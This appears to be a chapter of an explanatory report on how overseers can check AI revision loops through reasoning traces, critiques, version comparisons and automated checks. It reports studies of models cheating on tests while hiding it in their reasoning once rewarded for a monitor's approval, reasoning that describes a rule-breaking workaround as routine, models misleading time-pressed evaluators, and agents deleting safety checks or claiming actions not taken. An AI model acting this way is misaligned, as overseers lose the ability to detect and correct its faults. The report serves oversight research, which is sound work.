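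The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. In 2025, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to actions. (Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the test data.)

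OpenAI repeated the tests for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Reading the reasoning still helped the monitor substantially, but Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Astra's actions alone were more informative than Sol's, yet a monitor that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and tended to leave out the evidence the monitor needed. Much of the gap closed when the two models reasoned at similar length. But in a set of health questions where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In some coding tasks, Astra described a rule-breaking workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does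 not treat this wording as evidence of deliberate concealment.

The final answer sometimes revealed more than the reasoning did. On the same health questions, Astra's answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. An overseer who reads only the reasoning could miss something stated openly in the output.

OpenAI also found that an overseer could detect many highly destructive acts from actions alone. Reasoning helps most when the same action could be an honest mistake or a deliberate one. The clinic's overseer does not need to know which it was, because the wrong return rate has to be corrected either way. For ordinary work, reading the reasoning mainly helps an overseer find the assumption behind a figure more quickly.

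### How training changes reasoning

What a model's reasoning shows an overseer depends on what training has rewarded. In 2025 Baker and colleagues warned that training a model to satisfy a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide misbehaviour rather than stop misbehaving. Anwar and colleagues tested this with three tasks that allowed cheating. In the coding task, a program could pass two visible tests and fail a hidden one. In the maths task, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. The third was the translation into Lean. The monitor had access to the model's reasoning but not its output.

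| Training reward | Coding: cheating | Coding: monitor right | Maths: cheating | Maths: monitor right | Lean: cheating | Lean: monitor right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 95.7% | 92.5% | 99.1% | 31.9% | 85.1% | 16.0% |
| Task, plus the monitor's approval | 72.0% | 28.5% | 96.9% | 6.4% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| Both, plus reasoning that predicts the output | 11.9% | 88.9% | 1.3% | 94.3% | 25.8% | 51.2% |
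| Task and approval, plus the monitor being right | 5.5% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 6.3% | 80.8% |

In the coding task, the model trained only on the task cheated nearly every time, but its reasoning usually revealed the cheating. Adding a reward for the monitor's approval reduced cheating somewhat but made the reasoning far less useful for detecting it. The model still cheated in most cases, and the monitor was now usually wrong.

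The maths and Lean results show that reasoning can mislead even when no reward is attached to it. The model often wrote what looked like genuine working, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that used the trick. The researchers had steered the models towards cheating in the coding and maths tasks, so these rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

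Grading only a model's outputs can also affect its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) gives two ways this effect, which Marks and colleagues named feedback spillover, can happen. The output and the reasoning may tend to contain the same content, so penalising it in the output makes it rarer in both. The same weights also produce both texts, so a habit learned for one can carry over to the other. For example, penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its output can suppress mentions of it in the reasoning while the cheating continues.

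Spillover matters for revision loops because drafts are written for a critic to judge. A developer training a generator to satisfy a critic can leave its private reasoning ungraded, but cannot easily leave its drafts ungraded. Suppose a critic marks down clinic reports that admit uncertainty about the data. The generator may learn to leave such admissions out of its drafts and, through spillover, out of its reasoning too. An overseer would then lose the sentence they most needed, the one about repeated names. This is a prediction from the two mechanisms rather than a measured result.

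The argument for leaving a model's reasoning ungraded is that the model then has less incentive to make it look acceptable. OpenAI follows this policy, but disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

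Not grading reasoning is not enough to keep it informative. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, but Astra's monitorability still fell. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point in its title. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that training on checkable answers can make reasoning more monitorable, depending on the data and especially on how varied it is. Models that reasoned better did not necessarily reason more transparently. The gains in monitorability did not come mainly from models relying more on what they wrote, so they are not evidence of faithfulness.

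The case for grading rests on choosing a different reward. Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning that makes the model's own output predictable, without asking a monitor whether the reasoning looks innocent. The model makes several attempts at the same task. For each output, the method compares its probability after the reasoning that led to it with its average probability after all the sampled pieces of reasoning:

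reward = [log P(output after its own reasoning) − log(average P(output after each piece of reasoning))] ÷ output length

Suppose a model makes four attempts, and the output of one has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and almost 0 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is about 0.2, so the difference before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after all four, the difference is 0, so the model gets no credit for generic reasoning that could precede any answer.

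In the experiment, this reward reduced cheating and restored most of the monitor's accuracy on coding and maths, but on Lean the monitor was right only about half the time. The method also uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning in a private code would earn the reward as long as the model could read it. In one stress test, a small model developed reasoning like this, although it then did badly at the task.

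*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same lead researchers, adds a penalty that discourages private codes. The researchers first trained a model with 120 billion parameters to reason more briefly, as developers often do to save money, and then applied the method. On a set of hard science questions, the shorter reasoning lowered the model's monitorability score from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The extra training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the saving in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss. Another model judged legibility and coverage, so the scores do not show directly whether people would find more faults.

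The method also helped with a coding model that had learned to conceal its cheating. The share of cheats a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with few false alarms, and the model cheated on 27% of attempts, down from 86%. Anwar and colleagues point out that training can produce such gains by revealing what the model was already doing or by replacing it with different behaviour. Both are welcome, but only revealing the existing behaviour gives an overseer a better view of the original fault.

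These results support restricting what developers reward in a model's reasoning more than they support a ban on grading it. Rewarding reasoning for a critic's approval made it less informative in all three tasks. Rewarding it for leading a monitor to the right verdict worked best, but developers rarely know the right verdict for reports and plans. Rewarding predictability doesn't require them to know it and looks promising. However, the evidence comes from one research group, and the method does not ensure that the reasoning mentions the fault an overseer cares about. Until others have tested it more widely, leaving private reasoning ungraded is the safer default.

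### Reasoning that the overseer cannot read

An overseer often sees a summary of the reasoning because some providers withhold the original. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal activity, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a summary, and an explanation written for the user. They warn that a summary may omit hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Their experiments did not test summaries, but the clinic's case illustrates the risk. A summary could turn "Some names may repeat, but checking would take another step" into "checked the structure of the table", which would reassure an overseer about the part that went wrong.

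A model may also reason without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found that Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models when it cannot reason in text. Testing by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. An overseer may then have only the model's actions and output to read.

Some designs let a model do more computation without writing it down. A language model normally passes its input through a stack of processing layers once for each word or part of a word that it writes. A looped model passes it through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before writing each one. For example, a looped model with 48 layers and four passes has an effective depth of 192 layers. This loop is internal and, unlike a revision loop, produces no drafts or critiques.

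According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that OpenAI had used this design in Astra. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the design and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

Experimental evidence is less alarming so far. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, varied the number of passes in two small looped models from four to eight. They gave the models questions with extra information, such as a suggested answer, and measured how often a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the models had used it. When they instructed the smaller model to conceal the information, its monitorability score fell from 77.9%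 to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks stayed relatively stable.

The models usually solved about as many problems with the extra passes, so the declines did not simply reflect worse performance. But the clear declines appeared when the instructions called for concealment, which is unusual in a revision loop. Both models also normally use four passes, and might behave differently at a depth intended for regular use. Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. The models also differed in their training, which makes that comparison less precise.

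A written plan still has some value when an overseer can't see the drafting behind it. For example, the overseer can require the clinic's system to state what one row of the table represents before it calculates anything. The statement may not describe how the model reaches its answer, but the overseer can check it against the table.

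## What critiques show an overseer

A critic's feedback gives the generator instructions about what to change in a draft. An overseer can also read it as evidence of what was wrong with the draft and what may still be wrong.

The critique of the clinic's first draft helped both the generator and the overseer. It told the generator to divide by 960 and gave a reason that anyone could check against the task. But a critique can help one without helping the other. If the critic had written only "The percentage looks wrong, recalculate it", the generator might have found the right denominator, but the overseer would have learned nothing about the missed appointments. If the critic had written "Some patients may appear more than once", the generator might have added a reassuring sentence and kept the same figure, while an overseer could have opened the table and found the error.

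*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a system in which people's critiques guide a model's corrections to video captions. Each critique must be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one. An overseer can often do without the explanations. Complete coverage matters more, because an overseer who sees three flaws listed may assume there are no others.

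### Critiques as help for human evaluators

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran the founding experiment on using critiques to help people, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some people worked alone, and others also saw up to eight critiques from the model.

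People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious. For summaries written by the model, people working alone found a flaw in 54% of cases, and people with critiques found one in 78%.

To test whether the extra flaws were just false objections that people accepted too easily, the researchers had some people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Readers with critiques found that flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without them. The writers of those summaries also judged the readers' objections, and considered 71% valid when readers had critiques and 73% when they didn't. The critiques therefore helped people find real flaws, with little change in the share of bad objections.

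Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. People found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest model's summaries, but in fewer than 70% of the strongest model's. Even the best model's critiques were less helpful than people's.

The critiques were less clearly useful as instructions for revision. Large models produced better revisions with a well-chosen critique than without one. But when a model wrote eight revisions without any critique and kept the one it rated highest, the result seemed at least as good.

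### What a model can detect but does not explain

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to write down why. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by using each ability to choose an answer, then comparing the quality of the chosen answers:

1. **Generating.** The model writes one answer, and people rate it.
2. **Discriminating.** The model writes two answers to the same question and estimates the probability that each has a flaw. People rate the answer with the lower probability.
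3. **Critiquing.** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, then keeps the answer with the less serious flaw. People rate that answer.

One of the paper's measures is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model. Generating scores 50% by definition. Always choosing the better of two answers scores 75%, because half the time the chosen answer is the ordinary answer itself, which counts as half a win (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1). If discriminating scores 62% and critiquing scores 57%, the model's probabilities contain information about quality that its critiques don't give the person.

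On the summaries, discriminating did better than critiquing, and the gap showed no clear trend as models grew. Discriminating also did better on logic puzzles, but critiquing did better on addition and reading comprehension.

Part of the gap on summaries may arise because the model marks down answers whose style resembles a careless writer's, rather than because it recognises specific flaws and fails to describe them. But newer models also detect more than they can explain. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rejected some invalid proofs without giving the right reason.

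When a critic raises no objection, that is weak evidence that the draft is sound. If the critic also returns a score or a probability, a low value is a reason to read the draft even when the written feedback names no flaw.

Critics also miss many errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the reviewers together found 93, and the seven they missed were omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no reviewer mentioned its absence.

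Suppose half the papers in a set contain one error each, and the critic never objects to a sound paper. If the critic finds 71% of the errors, then of every 100 papers it would pass the 50 sound ones and 14 or 15 flawed ones, so about 22% of the papers it passed would still contain an error. If it finds 30% of the errors, 41% of the papers it passed would contain one.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. According to the survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a 2025 test used 91 errors that researchers had confirmed in their own published papers, and no model found more than 21.1% of them. Those models were older than most of Litvak's, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of planting errors.

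The clinic's report also omits how a patient with several appointments is counted, and a critic would have to notice that omission.

### Flaws found and flaws invented

A critic that reports more flaws will miss fewer, but some of the extra flaws it reports will not exist. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* using CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on those ratings.

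CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. However, critiques that made more claims were more likely both to catch a given bug and to include invented bugs or trivial complaints. The researchers controlled the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of:

value = predicted rating + k × number of passages criticised

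A higher k favours longer critiques, which point out more real bugs but also more nonexistent ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of k would help human evaluators most.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. An overseer who works this way will remove many false alarms but may still miss what the critic missed.

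The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique rated the answer substantially lower in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of the "flawless" answers. CriticGPT was useful for choosing which answers to recheck, but about three-quarters of its warnings did not lead to a substantially lower rating. It is now obsolete, and most of the tests of it used short programs.

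The trade-off persists in newer tools. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compared 15 AI code reviewers and found that those that commented more aggressively covered more problems but made more suggestions that developers ignored. In Litvak's experiment, the best reviewer made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were correct, and an overseer would have to read them all to find out.

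### How reliable model reviewers are in 2026

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on individual criticisms. For the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models. In the last column, a criticism counts only if it was correct, significant and well supported.

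| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models' criticisms were wrong or unclear more often than the best human reviewer's, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. People could make any number of criticisms, while each model could make at most five per paper, which may have kept out weaker ones. Of the three models, only GPT-5.2 had a statistically clear lead over the best human in the last column.

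For 83% of the human criticisms, the three AI reviewers together criticised the same part of the paper, but they made the same criticism for only 46%. An overseer can therefore use an AI critique to decide which passages to read, then judge independently what is wrong with them.

The AI reviews also overlapped more than the human reviews did. Two AI reviews shared 21% of their possible pairs of criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviews. Additional AI reviewers can still help, as Litvak's combined total of 93 errors showed, but they are a poor substitute for a varied group of people.

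According to the experts' comments, common causes of wrong criticisms included not knowing a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long files, and treating minor issues as major ones. People who received AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference noticed some of the same faults. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that they preferred AI reviews on six of nine criteria but thought them more likely to exaggerate minor issues and contain technical errors. About half (49.4%) agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed.

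Missing context is a common problem in software too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers attributed incorrect AI comments to a lack of unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% said the relevant code or documentation lay outside the proposed change. The clinic's critic was similarly limited because it never opened the table.

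A critique may also influence the overseer's judgement. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people using the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings had been 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have made their ratings more similar, but four people and one paper are far too few to establish this. As a simple precaution, overseers can note their own concerns before reading the critique.

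### Whether the flaw exists

Before relying on a critique, an overseer should check whether the flaw it describes exists, whether the revision fixed that flaw, and whether the revision changed anything else.

A critique's correct verdict on a solution does not establish that the flaw it describes exists. *RealCritic* reports a human assessment of critiques from an earlier benchmark, which had graded each critique by its verdict. Of the critiques assessed, 81.3% gave the right verdict, but nearly a third of those were poor.

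The quickest check is to read the passage the critique names. The clinic's critic objected that the draft divided by all 1,200 patients, and reading the draft confirms this. Other claims need a test. In Kim and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer claimed that a program would fail on certain inputs, quoted the responsible line and reported that a small trial had produced an error. An overseer can repeat that trial in minutes, but deciding whether the weakness affects the paper's conclusions takes more expertise.

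### Whether the revision fixed it

*RealCritic* scores a critique by whether it leads to a correct solution. A model receives a problem and a proposed solution, writes a critique and then gives its own solution. About half of the proposed solutions were already correct, so a model that left them all unchanged would score about 50%. On solutions from other models, o1-mini averaged 65.6% and GPT-4o 55.1%. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 26.8%, so it changed more solutions from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct.

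This method measures a critique's value as an instruction better than its value as evidence. A model could write a poor critique, ignore it and solve the problem again, and the critique would still pass. The researchers adjusted their prompts and checked the outputs to limit this shortcut.

A good critique can also fail because the generator does not use it properly. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models near-ideal feedback. After each wrong answer, a second model compared the attempt with the correct answer, and with a full solution where one existed, then explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model could try again until it was right or had made ten attempts.

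Every model stopped short of the accuracy it would have reached by using all the good feedback. On problems from AIME, a maths competition, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below that level. The researchers classified the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still had not solved. Depending on the model and the test, 63% to 100% of these failures came from not applying clear and accurate feedback. (The 100% figures include AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so they may describe a handful of failures.)

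The cause of the failures remains unclear. The models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps did not explain them, and different models failed on different questions. On multiple-choice tests, models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong. Removing earlier wrong answers from a pool of 25 new attempts helped, but did not close the gap.

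Feedback still helps a great deal, and newer results are more encouraging. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 89% of the problems in real conversations when it saw the user's feedback and 70% when it did not. A small model resolved 53% with the feedback and 26% without it. Both models left some problems unresolved despite accurate complaints, and the large model fixed most problems without seeing any complaint. An overseer who sees a critique therefore cannot infer that the flaw was fixed or, if it was, that the critique was the reason.

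In longer projects, a flaw can also return after it has been fixed. In an example from *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026), a program should reject any quantity of zero or less.

| Version | What happens | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A reviewer notices that the program accepts −3. | No |
| 1 | A developer reformats the line. | No |
| 2 | The program rejects negative numbers but accepts zero. | Partly |
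| 3 | A new function rejects zero and negative numbers. | Yes |
| 4 | A change to that function lets zero through again. | No |

A rule that closes a comment when the line it refers to changes would close this one at version 1. A test using the reviewer's example, −3, would pass from version 2 onwards, including version 4.

Alenezi measured such failures in artificial revision histories with 441 reported problems. Closing a comment whenever its lines changed marked the problem as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still present. Checking only until the first success caught none of the problems that returned. Repeating the tests whenever relevant code changed caught 80.4% of them, but wrongly marked problems as resolved 11% of the time. These rates show why a count of "resolved" comments is poor evidence of repair, but not how common the failures are in real projects, because the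 histories were constructed to contain them. An overseer should test the whole requirement, not just the critic's example, and repeat the test on the final version.

### Whether anything else changed

A revision can fix the flaw identified in a critique but also change something outside the critique's scope. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that models repairing code often rewrite more than the repair requires. The larger change can pass every test and still introduce new faults in behaviour that the tests do not cover. Telling models to preserve the original code substantially reduced the excess editing for most models, so a critique can usefully specify what to leave unchanged.

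The damage can accumulate when nobody checks for it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, leading models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 editing interactions. The errors were few but severe, and the models introduced them without warning.

The only change requested in the clinic's critique was a new denominator, but the generator also deleted the suspicious total of 1,200 patients. An overseer who compared the revision with the critique would see that the deletion was not requested.

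### Corrections that nobody wrote down

A model can also correct an error without writing a critique of it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four open-weight models and let the models continue. In one case, the model carried the mistake through its reasoning to a total of $20, but gave the correct final answer of $18.

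Three DeepSeek-R1 models often corrected mistakes silently. On school maths problems, 55% to 78% of their runs gave the correct answer even though the written reasoning still reached a wrong result. Fewer than 6% corrected the mistake openly. Qwen3-4B was more open, correcting the mistake in writing in 42.7% of runs and silently in 20.1%. Silent correction persisted on newly written problems, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question, which suggests that the models were not just ignoring their reasoning and solving the problem again.

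The researchers then looked for the source of these corrections in the models' internal activity. They calculated the difference between the average activity in runs with silent corrections and in ordinary correct runs. Adding this pattern to Qwen3-4B's activity raised its accuracy on problems with inserted mistakes from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The pattern therefore affects whether the model recovers from a mistake, although it may not be the whole mechanism.

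Silent correction was much rarer when the models made their own mistakes. It occurred in at most 1.9% of all runs without inserted errors, though many of those runs had no mistake to correct. When the reasoning on school maths problems was wrong, the final answer was still right in about 5% to 11% of cases, depending on the model. In ordinary use, therefore, an error in a model's reasoning will usually, but not always, appear in its output.

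## Checking final outputs and the changes between versions

Plans, drafts and critiques can help an overseer find a fault, but faults do harm through the final output, because that is what people use. An agent may abandon a shortcut that appears in an early draft, or reach the right answer after a wrong step in its reasoning. A flaw that a critique described correctly may also remain after the revision. The clinic's manager will act on the 15% figure regardless of what the trace contains.

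### Why revised outputs are harder to check

Because revision tends to remove careless slips first, a heavily revised output gives a reader fewer warnings even when serious errors remain.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs. Without web access, the underlying model often cited papers that did not exist. Training it to use search tools made invented papers much rarer, but subtler errors remained. In one answer, it attributed a "classical result" to a real 1976 paper that does not contain the result. A quick search is enough to expose an invented paper, but a reader would have to open the 1976 paper to find this error.

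Experiments with human evaluators also show that approval can increase when accuracy does not. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human feedback to answer reading questions and write programs. After the training, people working under time limits accepted more wrong outputs, although the outputs were no more accurate overall. Revising an output within one run until a reader is satisfied creates similar pressure to win approval, although it does not train the model.

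Rereading a polished output is a poor use of an overseer's time. Rebuilding one important figure from the source data or opening one cited document is more useful, because it can reveal errors that better wording cannot fix.

### Comparing versions

A comparison of two versions shows what a revision took out, which nobody can see by reading the newer version alone. Suppose the clinic has a small program that looks up who has booked a numbered slot, and an overseer has accepted this version:

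```python
def patient_in_slot(slots, number):
    if number < 1 or number > len(slots):
        raise ValueError("No such slot")
    return slots[number - 1]
```

The `if` statement is a bounds check, which stops the program when someone asks for a slot that does not exist. The last line subtracts 1 because Python numbers the items in a list from 0. The clinic asks an agent to make the program faster, and the agent returns this:

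```python
def patient_in_slot(slots, number):
    return slots[number - 1]
```

The clinic's tests use a day with three bookings, for Ames, Brook and Cole.

| Slot requested | Accepted version | Faster version | Covered by a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ames | Ames | Yes |
| 3 | Cole | Cole | Yes |
| 4 | Error | Error | No |
| 0 | Error | Cole | No |

The new function passes every test and is shorter and easier to read. But if a receptionist types 0, the program looks up item −1, which Python treats as the last item in the list, and shows Cole's booking.

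A comparison of the versions would show the two deleted lines. The overseer can then ask what they did and whether other code now does it. The deletion would be harmless if another part of the program already rejected slot numbers below 1. If not, the overseer can restore the check and add a test for slot 0, which would also catch the same error in later versions.

It is safest to compare each version with the last one somebody accepted, because a loop can remove a protection in several steps that each look harmless. An agent might move a bounds check into a separate function in one round, simplify the lookup in the next so that it no longer calls that function, and later delete the function because nothing uses it. Deleting unused code is good practice, so a reviewer who saw only that last change would probably approve it. A comparison with the accepted version would show that the check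 was missing.

Reviewing the changes between versions works less well when a revision rewrites most of the text, because the list of changes is then about as long as the document. It also cannot reveal an error that every version contains, such as counting the clinic's appointments as patients.

### Requirements that every revision must keep

An overseer who reviews deletions by hand has to recognise the important ones every time. After measuring how repeated revision weakened the security of code, Chen and colleagues built a system, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, that lists a program's protections in advance and rejects revisions that lose them. It works as follows:

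1. One agent searches the program for protective code. It looks for names that begin with words such as "validate", for familiar patterns such as a line that raises an error, and for functions that stand between a user's input and a sensitive operation.
2. A second agent writes the revision, with the list of protections as part of its instructions.
3. A third agent checks that the revision passes the tests, adds no vulnerability that a static analysis tool can detect, stays within a limit on lines added and deleted, and keeps the protections on the list. (Such a tool scans code for known weaknesses without running it.)
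4. If the revision fails, a fourth agent turns the reason into advice for the next attempt. When the attempts run out, the system keeps the previous version.

The agent that writes the revision may ask to move or replace protected code, but the replacement has to cover everything the original did. In the clinic's program, the line that raises an error would probably be protected, so the system would reject the faster version even though it passes every test.

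The analysis tool alone would have missed two changes described in the paper. When asked to improve performance, a model replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently discarded every error. When asked for an administrator shortcut, it created a route that skipped the permission checks. Neither change matched a known vulnerability pattern, but checking against the list of protections caught both.

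Chen and colleagues compared several methods over ten rounds of revision with GPT-5-Nano. The table shows the share of runs that ended with more hidden security problems, such as missing checks, than they started with. Claude Opus 4.5, which had no part in accepting revisions, counted the problems.

| Method | More vulnerabilities found by the analysis tool | More hidden security problems |
|---|---|---|
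| No protection | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Reject revisions that fail the tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Reject revisions that fail the analysis tool | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Reject revisions that fail either | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The zeros were guaranteed because those methods reject any revision that raises the tool's count. The last column is more informative, and SCAFFOLD-CEGIS did far better on it than any other method.

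Rejecting revisions with the analysis tool alone seemed to make hidden problems more common. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a passed scan as proof of safety and attempt larger changes. However, the percentages are consistent with 96 runs per method, which would mean that 20 runs had hidden problems instead of 12. Chance could produce that difference.

The paper also reports that 28.6% of GPT-4o's runs ended with more vulnerabilities even when it was asked to improve security. Comparing that figure with the 2.1% would be misleading, because the 28.6% comes from a different model and counts every vulnerability the analysis tool found, whatever its severity. The closest fair comparison for the 2.1% is the 10.4% for GPT-5-Nano with security instructions in its prompt.

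With this protection, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS completed only 77% of the requested revisions, compared with 100% when nothing could be rejected. Without the advice from failed attempts, it completed 66%. The programs were short, averaging 124 lines in a single file. A language model counted the hidden problems, although people confirmed the cases described above.

Chen and colleagues tested only code, but a clinic could apply the same idea to its reports by requiring every version to state both the number of appointments and the number of different patients. A report that omitted either number would fail the check, and one that gave 960 for both would be suspicious.

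### Checks written by another agent

Most everyday tasks come without tests or requirements, so someone has to write them. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote a check for each task before any other agent attempted it. The check is a program that examines what an agent leaves behind and returns a pass or a fail. The agent writing the check sees the task and the starting files, but no reference solution or attempt.

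Veritas gives an ordinary coding agent a description of the evidence its check will receive, nine principles for writing checks, and a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations. The library supplies requirements that a task may leave unstated, such as getting a customer's confirmation before issuing a refund.

The instructions also rank the database above the agent's messages when the two conflict, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. In one customer service task, the database had no record of an identity check. A check written without Veritas still approved the work because the conversation contained a date of birth, while the Veritas check rejected it.

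To measure the quality of the checks, the researchers compared their verdicts with those of each benchmark's official checker. Simple agreement can be misleading. If 90% of attempts are wrong, a check that fails everything will agree with the official verdict 90% of the time. They therefore used Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

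Suppose the official checker passes 50 of 100 attempts, and the generated check passes 40 of those and fails the other 60. The two agree on 90 attempts. By chance, both would pass an attempt 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time and both would fail it 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time, so they would agree 50% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A check that failed to return a verdict counted as wrong.

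The table compares Veritas with the best of seven ordinary coding agents on each type of task. All of them ran on the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Type of task | Best ordinary agent | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Fixing software | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Working at a command line | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Scientific computing | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas led on all four, but the margins are modest and the main results come from a single run of each system. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, did better than Veritas on the three task types with enough results to compare.

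The generated checks erred mainly by rejecting correct work. On the command-line tasks, Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In a revision loop, each false rejection could lead the system to introduce errors into a correct draft.

Official checkers more often made the opposite mistake and passed work that should have failed. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, Zhang and colleagues took a correct solution to each task and removed one section at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks, the checker gave full marks to at least one incomplete solution. On 23 of 146 customer service tasks, the checker gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. The researchers measured agreement only on tasks where the official checker had passed a set of tests like these, though those checkers could still be wrong about other attempts.

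An overseer can test any set of checks by deleting something important from a good version and seeing whether a check fails. If the clinic had removed its bounds check and run its tests before asking for a faster program, it would have found that no test covered slot 0.

### Formal proof

Mathematics has the most reliable check on an output. The proof assistant Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and from results it has already checked. Once a proof has been properly checked, an overseer does not need the plans, drafts or critiques to know that the theorem, as written in Lean, is true.

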